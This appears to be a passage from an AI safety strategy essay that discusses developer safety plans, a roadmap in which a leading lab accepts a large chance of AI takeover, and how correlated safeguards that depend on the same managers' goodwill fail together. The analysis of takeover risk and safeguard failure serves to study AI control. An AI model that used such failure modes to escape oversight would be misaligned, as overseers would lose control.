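One weakness of the scale is that it combines several things that can vary separately. Governments decide whether Plan A or B happens, however much developers are willing to spend on safety. A developer that would spend time and money on safety may also accept a large risk. The draft roadmap for Plan C assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months, whose managers would slow down for several months but would also accept a large chance of AI takeover to improve their odds of winning. The roadmap describes a takeover as arguably the most likely result even with such a company, and predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably. An analyst therefore needs to estimate separately how much time and money a developer will spend on safety and how much risk it will accept to win.

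*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that still work when most of their assumptions fail. Suppose a plan has three safeguards that fail independently, each with a 50% chance of working. The plan has a 12.5% chance of success if it needs all three, and an 87.5% chance if any one is enough. But if all the safeguards depend on the goodwill of the same managers, they will mostly fail together, and the chance of success stays close to 50% however many there are.
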